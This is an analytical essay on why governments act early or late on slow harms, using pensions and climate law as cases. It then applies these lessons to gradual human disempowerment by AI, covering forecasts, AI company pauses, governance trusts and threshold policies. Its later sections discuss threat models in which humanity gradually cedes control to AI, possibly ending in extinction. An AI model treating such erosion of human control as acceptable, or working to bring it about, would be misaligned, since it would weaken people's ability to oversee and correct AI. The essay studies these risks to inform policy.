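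Britain's Climate Change Act sets no fines or prison terms for missing a target, so it works mainly through embarrassment and the courts. Judges can order ministers to produce a credible plan, but not to build what it calls for. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's climate strategy was unlawful because it didn't show properly how its policies would meet the act's emissions limits. The government wrote a new plan, which the court also rejected in 2024.

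Britain met its first three limits, and its emissions have fallen by about half since 1990. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the act, because the early limits were fairly easy to meet, the financial crisis cut emissions, and a separate carbon tax helped drive coal out of electricity generation. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan (2021) interviewed people involved in British climate policy, who said the act had made debate better informed and helped keep the main parties in agreement.

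The House of Commons passed the act by 463 votes to 3, with Conservative support, but that agreement has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, and Reform UK has promised to abandon net zero. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May called Badenoch's promise a "catastrophic mistake". A government with a majority could repeal the act in months, and the next election is due by August 2029.

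Ministers can also weaken climate policy without changing the act. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 while keeping the 2050 target. But some policies would probably outlast a repeal, because a contract with a company can bind a future government more tightly than a target set in law. The government has guaranteed many wind farms a fixed price for fifteen years, and it would have to compensate their owners if it broke those contracts. Carney's guarantee for carbon credits in Alberta works the same way.

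### Offices for future generations

A few countries have appointed an official to defend people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 act. Public bodies there must set long-term goals and consider how their decisions will affect later generations. The commissioner can review what these bodies do but can't block their decisions. The bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish a reason for refusing.

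Supporters of the act often cite the M4 relief road, a motorway that would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended approval. Drakeford gave both the cost and the environmental damage as reasons, so the act probably helped but may not have been decisive. But when campaigners tried to use the act against a school closure, a High Court judge called its main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found good examples but not the change across the public sector that the act was meant to bring. The Welsh parliament could abolish the commissioner's post with an ordinary law.

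Hungary gave its commissioner more power. From 2008 Sándor Fülöp could investigate complaints, demand documents, join court cases and call for a halt to activities that damaged the environment. His office objected to a straw-burning power station in the Tokaj wine region. The plant was never built, but local winemakers had also opposed it. When Viktor Orbán's party won enough seats to write a new constitution, it merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office from 2012, and the commissioner became a deputy with fewer staff and weaker powers.

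Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. He could examine bills, demand information from the government and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay a vote. Some members of parliament resented the interference and the expense. Parliament didn't appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006, and it repealed the law in 2010.

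Of the three offices, the Welsh one has the weakest powers and is the only one that has kept them. Three cases can't establish a rule, and Hungary's government was weakening many independent bodies at the time. But the pattern makes sense, because an office that can delay a minister's plans makes enemies now, while the people it protects can't defend it. By contrast, employers and unions can defend a pension fund, and bondholders can defend a central bank.

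### What did the successes have in common?

Several of these governments had a near-term trigger. Americans faced missed pension payments, and Canadians read an official forecast with a date in it. Such a trigger lets people blame a politician this year for a slow harm. But it can be too weak. The American trustees publish a date every year, and so far politicians have always left the problem to their successors.

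Governments also find it easier to act early when someone benefits soon. The 1983 reform kept cheques going to people who were already retired, and the Bank of England's independence lowered the cost of government borrowing almost at once. Britain's climate policy created a wind industry that wants the policy to continue. Canada is a weaker example because workers paid more for years before they gained anything, although employers did get a promise that contributions would stop rising.

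Most of the successes also had delayed costs. A policy investment by definition costs something now, but governments can spread the costs over time. Canada took six years to raise its pension contributions, and the higher American retirement age affected nobody for seventeen years. The Climate Change Act, passed in 2008, set a target for 2050, beyond the likely careers of the MPs who voted on it. Delay makes a law easier to pass but gives its opponents time to organise before the costs take effect. The higher American retirement age has survived so far, and the Climate Change Act is now facing this kind of opposition.

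*Cross-party ownership* is the condition people mention most, though the evidence for it is mixed. It clearly mattered for pensions, where both sides had to share the blame. But the Conservatives opposed the Bank of England's independence in 1997 and accepted it three years later, whereas they voted for the Climate Change Act and now want to repeal it. Initial agreement seems to matter less than whether a policy gives the opposition a reason to keep it once they are in power.

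### The failures that nobody studies

This list could easily mislead because it comes mostly from successes. When a government ignores a warning, there is usually no signing ceremony, commission report or book. The same conditions might have been present in dozens of failures.

The American record allows a partial check, because failed attempts there were documented. Presidents set up further bipartisan commissions on Social Security in 2001 and on the national debt in 2010, but neither led to reform. The 2010 commission's plan won 11 of 18 votes when it needed 14. The 1977 Social Security reform had a trigger, support from both business and labour, and official forecasts that it would last fifty years, but it failed within six. Cross-party commissions look much less effective when the unsuccessful ones are counted, and an immediate threat to pensions looks more important.

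A proper test would start from warnings rather than from reforms. Researchers could collect every official forecast, in every country, that a public pension fund would run out, and record what the government did over the next ten years. They could then see whether governments with the four conditions acted more often than those without them. Nobody can yet say which of the four conditions are necessary, because there are only a handful of successes to compare.

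### Is it undemocratic to bind later governments?

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to rule the next. Later voters may have different values, and they will know more. A rule that is hard to change can also make a mistake hard to correct. If Canada's chief actuary had been wrong in the 1990s, Canadians would have overpaid into their pension plan for years.

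The usual reply is that inaction also constrains people later. A future parliament can repeal a carbon target far more easily than it can remove carbon dioxide from the air. This is a good argument for preventing irreversible harm but a weaker one for early pension reform, since a later government can still raise contributions, though the rate would have to be higher and fewer workers would be paying it.

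The objection is also weaker against these devices because none of them takes away a later majority's right to choose. It is strongest against central banks, where unelected officials make decisions that put people out of work. Voters can accept this more easily because the task is narrow and they can check the results. An official with a veto over anything that might affect the future would have far wider power and no comparable test of success, so it is reasonable that Wales provided only for advice and a duty to reply to it.

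Canada's pension rules strike a better balance than most. Governments can lower contributions if enough provinces agree, and they did so in 2026. But the law required the chief actuary to publish the effects first, so members of parliament had the forecast for 2100 three weeks before the cut became law.

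## Is gradual AI disempowerment a slow harm of this kind?

The pension reforms in Canada and the United States depended on workers and employers who could make trouble for a government that ignored them. Some AI researchers fear that people will gradually lose that kind of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system plots a takeover. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand a little more work to AI because it did it better or more cheaply, and nobody would need to intend this loss of control.

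### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The researchers suspect the second reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

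Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, a share that has barely changed in a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI could do almost all mental work, workers would have few other tasks to move to, and much of the money they now earn would go to whoever owned the AI.

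A company that wanted to keep people in charge would struggle against competitors that let AI make decisions faster and more cheaply. Expectations could speed up the shift to AI. A student who expects AI to read X-rays has little reason to train for years as a radiologist, so a hospital that later wants human radiologists will find fewer of them.

Governments need people for similar reasons. Suppose a government collects £800 billion a year in tax from its citizens. Schools cost it £50 billion, and without them citizens would eventually pay 10% less tax, a loss of £80 billion. Even a government that cared only about money would keep the schools open. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the tax and citizens pay only £100 billion. Closing the schools would save £50 billion and lose £10 billion. Voters could still insist on schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason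 to provide them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar income and so can give less attention to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that check.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, share and respond to material could keep spreading such an idea without them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies could then easily imitate Sydney.

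### Why one loss could lead to another

An obvious objection is that these systems restrain each other. If companies stop needing workers, for instance, the government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state for income just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent such taxes, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

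People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, comparing it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to get even food and energy because AI systems could outbid them for land and electricity. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

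The step most open to doubt is that governments will serve people less if they need them less. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments look after them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it remained one. Votes and laws can evidently protect people whose work a government doesn't need. But neither example fully tests this, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax.

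### Steady decline or sudden collapse?

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) had already contrasted "decisive" risks, in which one overwhelming event ruins humanity's future, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms add up until they cross a critical threshold. In the paper's main scenario, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken society, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

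In Kulveit and colleagues' account, gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. The economy could keep growing while people mattered less and less to it. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a well-known philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI covers too few of the ways disaster could happen.

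*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a small precedent for a gradual build-up that ends suddenly. Automated trading spread through American stock markets over several years. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped erase almost $1 trillion of market value within minutes. Prices rebounded in under half an hour, so the crash is a better example of gradual build-up than of permanent damage.

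A collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would get the public's attention, but too late to be useful. The pension forecasts worked as triggers because they gave a date while the fund still had money.

### How similar is it to climate change?

| | Climate change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Small additions | Each tonne of carbon dioxide | Each job or decision handed to AI |
| Early private gain | Cheap energy | Cheaper work and faster decisions |
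| Delayed, shared cost | A hotter planet | Less say over the economy and the state |
| Single event | None, though disasters draw attention | None, or a collapse at the end |
| Reversal | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years | People may lack the power to reverse it |
| Agreed measure | Carbon dioxide in the air | None |
| Effect on those who must respond | Mostly leaves them able to act | Weakens them |

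The first five rows strongly support treating gradual disempowerment as the same kind of problem, but Chin's classification counts against the comparison. Chin labels the climate damage from AI data centres "externalized", because it falls on outsiders, but labels gradual loss of control "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved.

That label is hard to accept. If a bank replaces its loan officers with AI, it keeps the savings, while the effects on workers' bargaining power and the government's tax base spread across the whole country. Even a bank that planned a century ahead would have much the same reason to do it, so Roe's objection to blaming short horizons applies here too. But Chin is right that almost everyone will take part in the spread of AI, as a worker, customer or shareholder, and could lose influence because of it.

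Chin also points out that this risk is hard to manage at its source because people want capable AI. A power company can replace coal with wind and still sell the same electricity, but there may be no such substitute for capable AI, because the ability that makes a system useful to an employer is often the same one that makes a human employee unnecessary.

#### Nobody knows how to measure it

Human influence has no unit of measurement, unlike carbon dioxide, which governments can measure in parts per million and tax by the tonne. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws.

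Labour's share of GDP and wages could both mislead as measures of human influence. A manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends still draws a salary, so labour's share of GDP would not reflect her loss of influence. Wages could even rise at first as people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. A finance minister who tracked wages would therefore have little warning of the collapse.

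Without an agreed measure, no official can publish a forecast like the one showing when Canada's pension fund would run out. A tax is also harder to design. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing the revenue that AI generates, but a simple version would fall equally on a tool that helps a doctor find tumours and one that replaces a minister's advisers.

#### The response gets weaker with delay

A government that delays climate policy faces a bigger problem later, but it can still pass a carbon tax. If gradual disempowerment goes far enough, delay also takes away the means of responding. Strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' work, and a parliament may come to rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws meant to limit it. The pension deals happened because organised groups could block each other, but unions whose members no longer had jobs would struggle to block anything.

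Climate change and gradual AI disempowerment are also hard to reverse for different reasons. Warming is hard to undo because of physics, however determined people are. A country that relied too heavily on AI could in principle decide to cut back the next day. In practice, it might lack trained people to take over, and it would fear falling behind countries that carried on. Early overreliance on AI should therefore be easier to correct than early carbon emissions, though late overreliance may be just as hard.

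### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that both accounts include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. History suggests that people fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many people AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine breakers were.

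Jedlička also doubts that the process would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies. The same technology could therefore spread at different speeds and provoke different conflicts.

People may react to predictions about AI before the technology arrives, and their fear could lead them to prevent what was predicted. This is the reverse of a bank run, in which enough customers believe a bank will fail that they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which these early reactions to AI become strong enough to redirect its development. On this view, a paper that warns of gradual disempowerment makes it slightly less likely.

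The criticism is useful but overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, including regulation, taxes and cultural norms that favour human control. They expect these measures to buy time rather than solve the problem, because the more of AI's benefits a measure gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If some countries hold back on AI, the richest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. National differences could therefore protect people, as Jedlička hopes, but they could also put the countries that protect their people at an economic disadvantage.

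The historical examples are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers often had little lasting effect, and textile production kept mechanising. The screenwriters did win limits on the use of AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that some risks become clear only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels.

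Still, people who lose their jobs to AI may resist, because they can vote and know what they have lost, whereas many of climate change's victims are not yet born. This difference is probably the best reason to expect governments to respond early to AI.

But they may respond to people's loss of pay rather than their loss of influence. Workers who lose their pay will demand money, and a government can satisfy them with a generous income funded by AI companies. That would remove the most visible sign of trouble while leaving people more dependent on the state, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues warn about. To preserve people's influence, a government would have to do something that few protesters are likely to ask for.

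### How soon could it happen?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), a technology podcast host, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, AI would speed up its own development and at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier this year, Patel would have put this most of a decade away.

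Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change of mind. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a $1 million reward, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because progress in AI research comes largely from trying many ideas and measuring which ones work. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase was probably due to its use of AI.

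Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through such a burst of self-improvement, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of the same burst before 2029 at more than 50%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change how they work. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the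 papers. Two of the three had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Even Patel calls the idea that today's models can take over office work in general "totally wrong" (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Patel says the models' limited ability to learn holds back their productivity.

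None of these forecasts gives a date for disempowerment itself, which would also require institutions to adopt AI and then stop responding to people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has given one, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. His personal and unusually pessimistic estimate is a 40% chance that humanity will cede control of the Earth between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction.

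### What a shorter time scale changes

Suppose again that preventing a harm costs 10 now and the harm will cost 100. The table shows how much the harm counts today if it arrives after two four-year terms, in 2040, or in forty years. The higher discount rate is roughly the one American chief executives reported using.

| Years until the harm | Value today at 7% | Value today at 12% |
|---|---|---|
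| 8 | 58.2 | 40.4 |
| 14 | 38.8 | 20.5 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

If AI disempowers people within eight or even fourteen years, impatience is no longer a good explanation for failing to prevent it. A leader who cares only about what happens during a single four-year term would still ignore it, but one who hopes for a second term, or expects to be alive when it happens, would have a reason to act.

A shorter wait doesn't change who suffers the harm. A company that would suffer 1% of the harm in eight years values its share at less than 0.6 today, so it would not spend the 10. The fast version of gradual disempowerment therefore looks more like the overfishing of the Grand Banks than the tragedy of the horizon. The comparison is hopeful in one way, because limits would protect the same people they restrained, but each crew had a reason to keep fishing while the others did.

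The shorter wait also leaves less time to respond. Canada took six years to phase in higher pension contributions, and Britain sets its emissions limits about twelve years ahead. If people have eight years, a reform as gradual as Canada's would have to begin within two. Delaying the costs helped most of the earlier successful reforms pass, and governments would find that harder to do in so little time. If full automation comes in 2040, governments have fourteen years, not much less than the seventeen Canada had, but they would start without an agreed measure of the problem.

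If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments will have more time to respond. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear institutions down. The two groups disagree partly about whether the obstacles to AI will last. A regulator who can refuse to approve an untested drug slows AI's spread and also exercises the human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. Disempowerment has not gone very far as long as people in such positions can still refuse.

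The hardest case for governments lies between the fast and slow forecasts. AI might match human experts by 2030, and companies might reorganise around it within one electoral term, while ministers and voters still appeared to be in charge until the 2040s. This would still be a slow harm, but the easiest time to prevent it would have been the first few years.

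## Could institutions be moved to act on gradual disempowerment in time?

If a respected official body published an accurate report showing that people were losing influence to AI, governments could no longer say they did not know, and people who disagree about the danger would have the same facts to argue from. But the report would lack two things that Canada's chief actuary supplied in the 1990s: a date when the pension fund would run out and a contribution rate that would prevent it. An honest report on disempowerment could give only a wide range of dates. It also could not recommend a tested remedy because, as Kulveit and colleagues write, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

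A warning helps people who don't see a harm, but it does much less for those who see it and care more about this year, or who expect someone else to bear it. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 is an example. The company's prospectus included warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Investors still made the offering the largest on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

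Those investors may have fully believed the warning. One person's refusal to buy shares in AI companies would not make AI safer, and someone who expects AI to take her job has a reason to buy more, because the shares may rise as her wages fall. An honest warning about disempowerment can therefore speed it up by prompting people to invest in AI.

The best-informed people have the same difficulty. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI research will become automated faster than people can control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The signatories already understood the danger and worked for the companies creating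 it, so better information would not have freed them from that pressure.

### Applying the conditions for early action

Governments that acted early on slowly developing problems mostly had a near-term trigger, someone who benefited soon, costs that came later, and support from more than one party.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't happen on a specific date, but it could bring forward one that officials already publish. Social Security's trustees expect its retirement fund to run out in 2032. Most of the fund's income comes from a tax on wages, so if AI held wages 10% below the forecast, that tax would bring in roughly 10% less and the fund would run out sooner. Congress could hardly ignore this. But it could tax AI companies to pay the pensions without giving people any more say over the economy.

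Some people would gain quickly from limits on AI, including workers in threatened professions and firms that audit AI systems, and an AI company might too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic, which he runs, attracts recruits with responsible practices. He asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those employers then take more interest in the same practices. This probably works for practices AI researchers care about, such as careful testing, but few researchers are likely to choose an employer because its products replace fewer workers.

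One advantage of acting early on gradual disempowerment is that much of the cost is delayed. A law that reserves certain decisions for people, such as whether to refuse someone a benefit, costs almost nothing while people still make most of those decisions. The cost rises only as AI gets better at making them.

The European Union's experience shows how fragile such a law can be. Its AI Act of 2024 set requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. One is that someone with the training and authority to overrule the system must oversee it. Most of these requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

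The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late, some countries had not yet named the authorities who would enforce the rules, and it wanted to reduce costs for business. The first two are good reasons, because a company can't follow an unwritten standard. They also mean the delay may not be a case of time inconsistency, since lawmakers had learned something new. But governments caused some of the lateness, and opponents now have another sixteen months to weaken the duties.

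Shared ownership is easiest to find among the AI companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Agreement among companies that sell AI is a poor substitute for agreement between political parties. People who stand to lose influence to AI had no veto over the accord, unlike Canada's provinces, which could block a pension deal they disliked.

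### What AI companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could still halt a training run at the company, calls the old policy "the mast it untied", after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company's own policy is a weak commitment device because the company can rewrite the policy when following it becomes expensive.

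Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

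The delay matters less for the world than for Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its research during the delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on more capable AI for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would mean a delay of three and a half to five months.

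Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and explained that waiting achieves so little because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

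Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland's group thinks that would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

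Even a long delay would help with gradual disempowerment only if governments used it to change institutions. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, because an obedient system can still replace workers and officials. Five months is also short compared with the time earlier reforms such as Canada's took.

The company proposal closest to this concern came from OpenAI, also on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

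A limit on how clever AI can be would leave much of the problem unsolved, though. A system no smarter than an accountant could still replace accountants if it cost a tenth as much. The limit would help more in courts and parliaments, where people could keep checking AI's work as long as they could understand it.

| Measure | Effect on sudden dangers | Effect on slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
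| Anthropic's six-week delay | Better security and alignment | Almost none |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slower self-improvement | About four more weeks, if it applies throughout |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Little |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Safeguards before each step | People can check AI for longer, but it can still replace them |
| EU high-risk duties, postponed | Little | People oversee decisions about jobs, loans and benefits |

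The companies concentrated on sudden dangers, and lawmakers postponed the measure that best fits gradual disempowerment. Much of the reason is probably that a developer suffers within months if its model is stolen or causes a disaster, whereas people's loss of influence mostly harms those outside the company.

### Can a trust hold out against investors?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the total sale at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. It will need tolerant investors, because it expects to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A six-week delay in releasing a new model could remove a large part of that model's sales from one quarter's results, because six weeks is nearly half a quarter.

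Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission against shareholders' interests. So far investors have not obviously punished caution. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate caution, because it covers only one morning, the delay was short, and Amodei had also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

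Ordinary shareholders can't vote the company's founders out because, as Lichtenberg explains, the seven of them jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints four of the seven directors. This arrangement protects managers from the fear of losing their jobs after missing a profit target, which seems to be one reason other companies cut research. But the company could still run out of money if investors refuse to buy new shares.

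The trust somewhat resembles an independent central bank, and one of its trustees, Ben Bernanke, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But nobody publishes a monthly figure for the long-term benefit of humanity, as statisticians do for inflation. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) says in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement isn't public, and presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

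*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found no clear answer in the prospectus to who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Even a board with the formal power to make a decision may be unable to enforce it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not over AI safety, so the episode is better evidence of the limits of a board's power than of how cautious a board would be about a dangerous model.

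OpenAI's safety committee has since gained explicit authority to stop a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, but the foundation also owns 26% of it. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

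These arrangements might stop one reckless release, but they are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, which could come from thousands of customers replacing their staff with models that the trustees had rightly judged safe. Anthropic could turn such customers away, but they would buy from a competitor. Roe's objection applies here too, because a trust can lengthen a company's time horizon without making the company bear the harm it causes to others.

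### Thresholds set in advance

The indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP, would be most useful if governments decided beforehand how to respond when one reached a certain level. Otherwise, economic growth could hide people's loss of influence, since a finance minister with record revenues has little reason to look for a problem. Canada's automatic pension rule is a precedent for setting a response in advance.

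Setting a rule in advance would also help because politics is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If lawmakers agree on a threshold now, they won't have to negotiate one during an emergency.

Choosing the threshold for action is difficult if the change speeds up. Suppose 60% of a government's revenue comes from taxes on people's earnings. AI reduces that share by one percentage point in the first year, and the fall doubles each year after that. Over five years, the share drops to 59%, 57%, 53%, 45% and then 29%. A law that requires action below 50% would be triggered in year 4, but if statisticians need a year to publish the figure, ministers learn about it when the share is already 29%. A threshold of 58% would be crossed two years earlier, but an ordinary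 recession might trigger it too, and after several false alarms ministers would learn to ignore it.

The share of tax that comes from earnings is also only a rough guide to influence. A more direct test would be whether people could still take over. A tax office could switch off its AI for one day a year and record how much of the normal work its staff completed. If the figure fell from 80% to 30%, a named official would have to explain the drop that year, and the office could hire and train people while experienced staff were still there to teach them. The test would take a day's work, and it would measure dependence on AI better than influence over it, because staff who could do the job unaided might still approve whatever the system recommended on the other days.

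### Would job losses lead to the right policies?

Job losses are the near-term harm most likely to make governments act. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists "serious economic disruption" alongside misuse and loss of control. Campaigners could use job losses to win support for policies that also protect human influence.

The cheapest remedy for the visible harm may do nothing about the slow one. Coal-fired power stations cause both acid rain and climate change. Many operators dealt with acid rain by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke but leave the carbon dioxide. Closing the stations would have solved both problems, but scrubbers were cheaper. Income payments to people who lose their jobs could similarly relieve hardship without addressing the loss of influence.

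Counting jobs would also direct attention to the wrong ones. A government under pressure would try harder to save 100,000 call-centre jobs than the jobs of 200 officials who draft the national budget, although losing the officials might weaken human control far more. A cap on AI's share of corporate decisions has a similar flaw, because companies could meet it by paying people to sign forms they hadn't read. If campaigners predict mass unemployment by 2030 and it doesn't come, the public may dismiss the slower danger too.

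These are good reasons not to rely on job losses alone, but some policies would help with both problems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay taxes and follow rules when they hire people, but face few equivalents when they use AI. Suppose a worker earns £40,000 and a 15% tax on wages brings the employer's cost to £46,000. An AI system doing the same work for £43,000 is cheaper only because of the tax. Taxing the two equally would keep the worker in her job and leave her with some bargaining power. Equal taxes would no longer protect her job once the AI cost £4,000.

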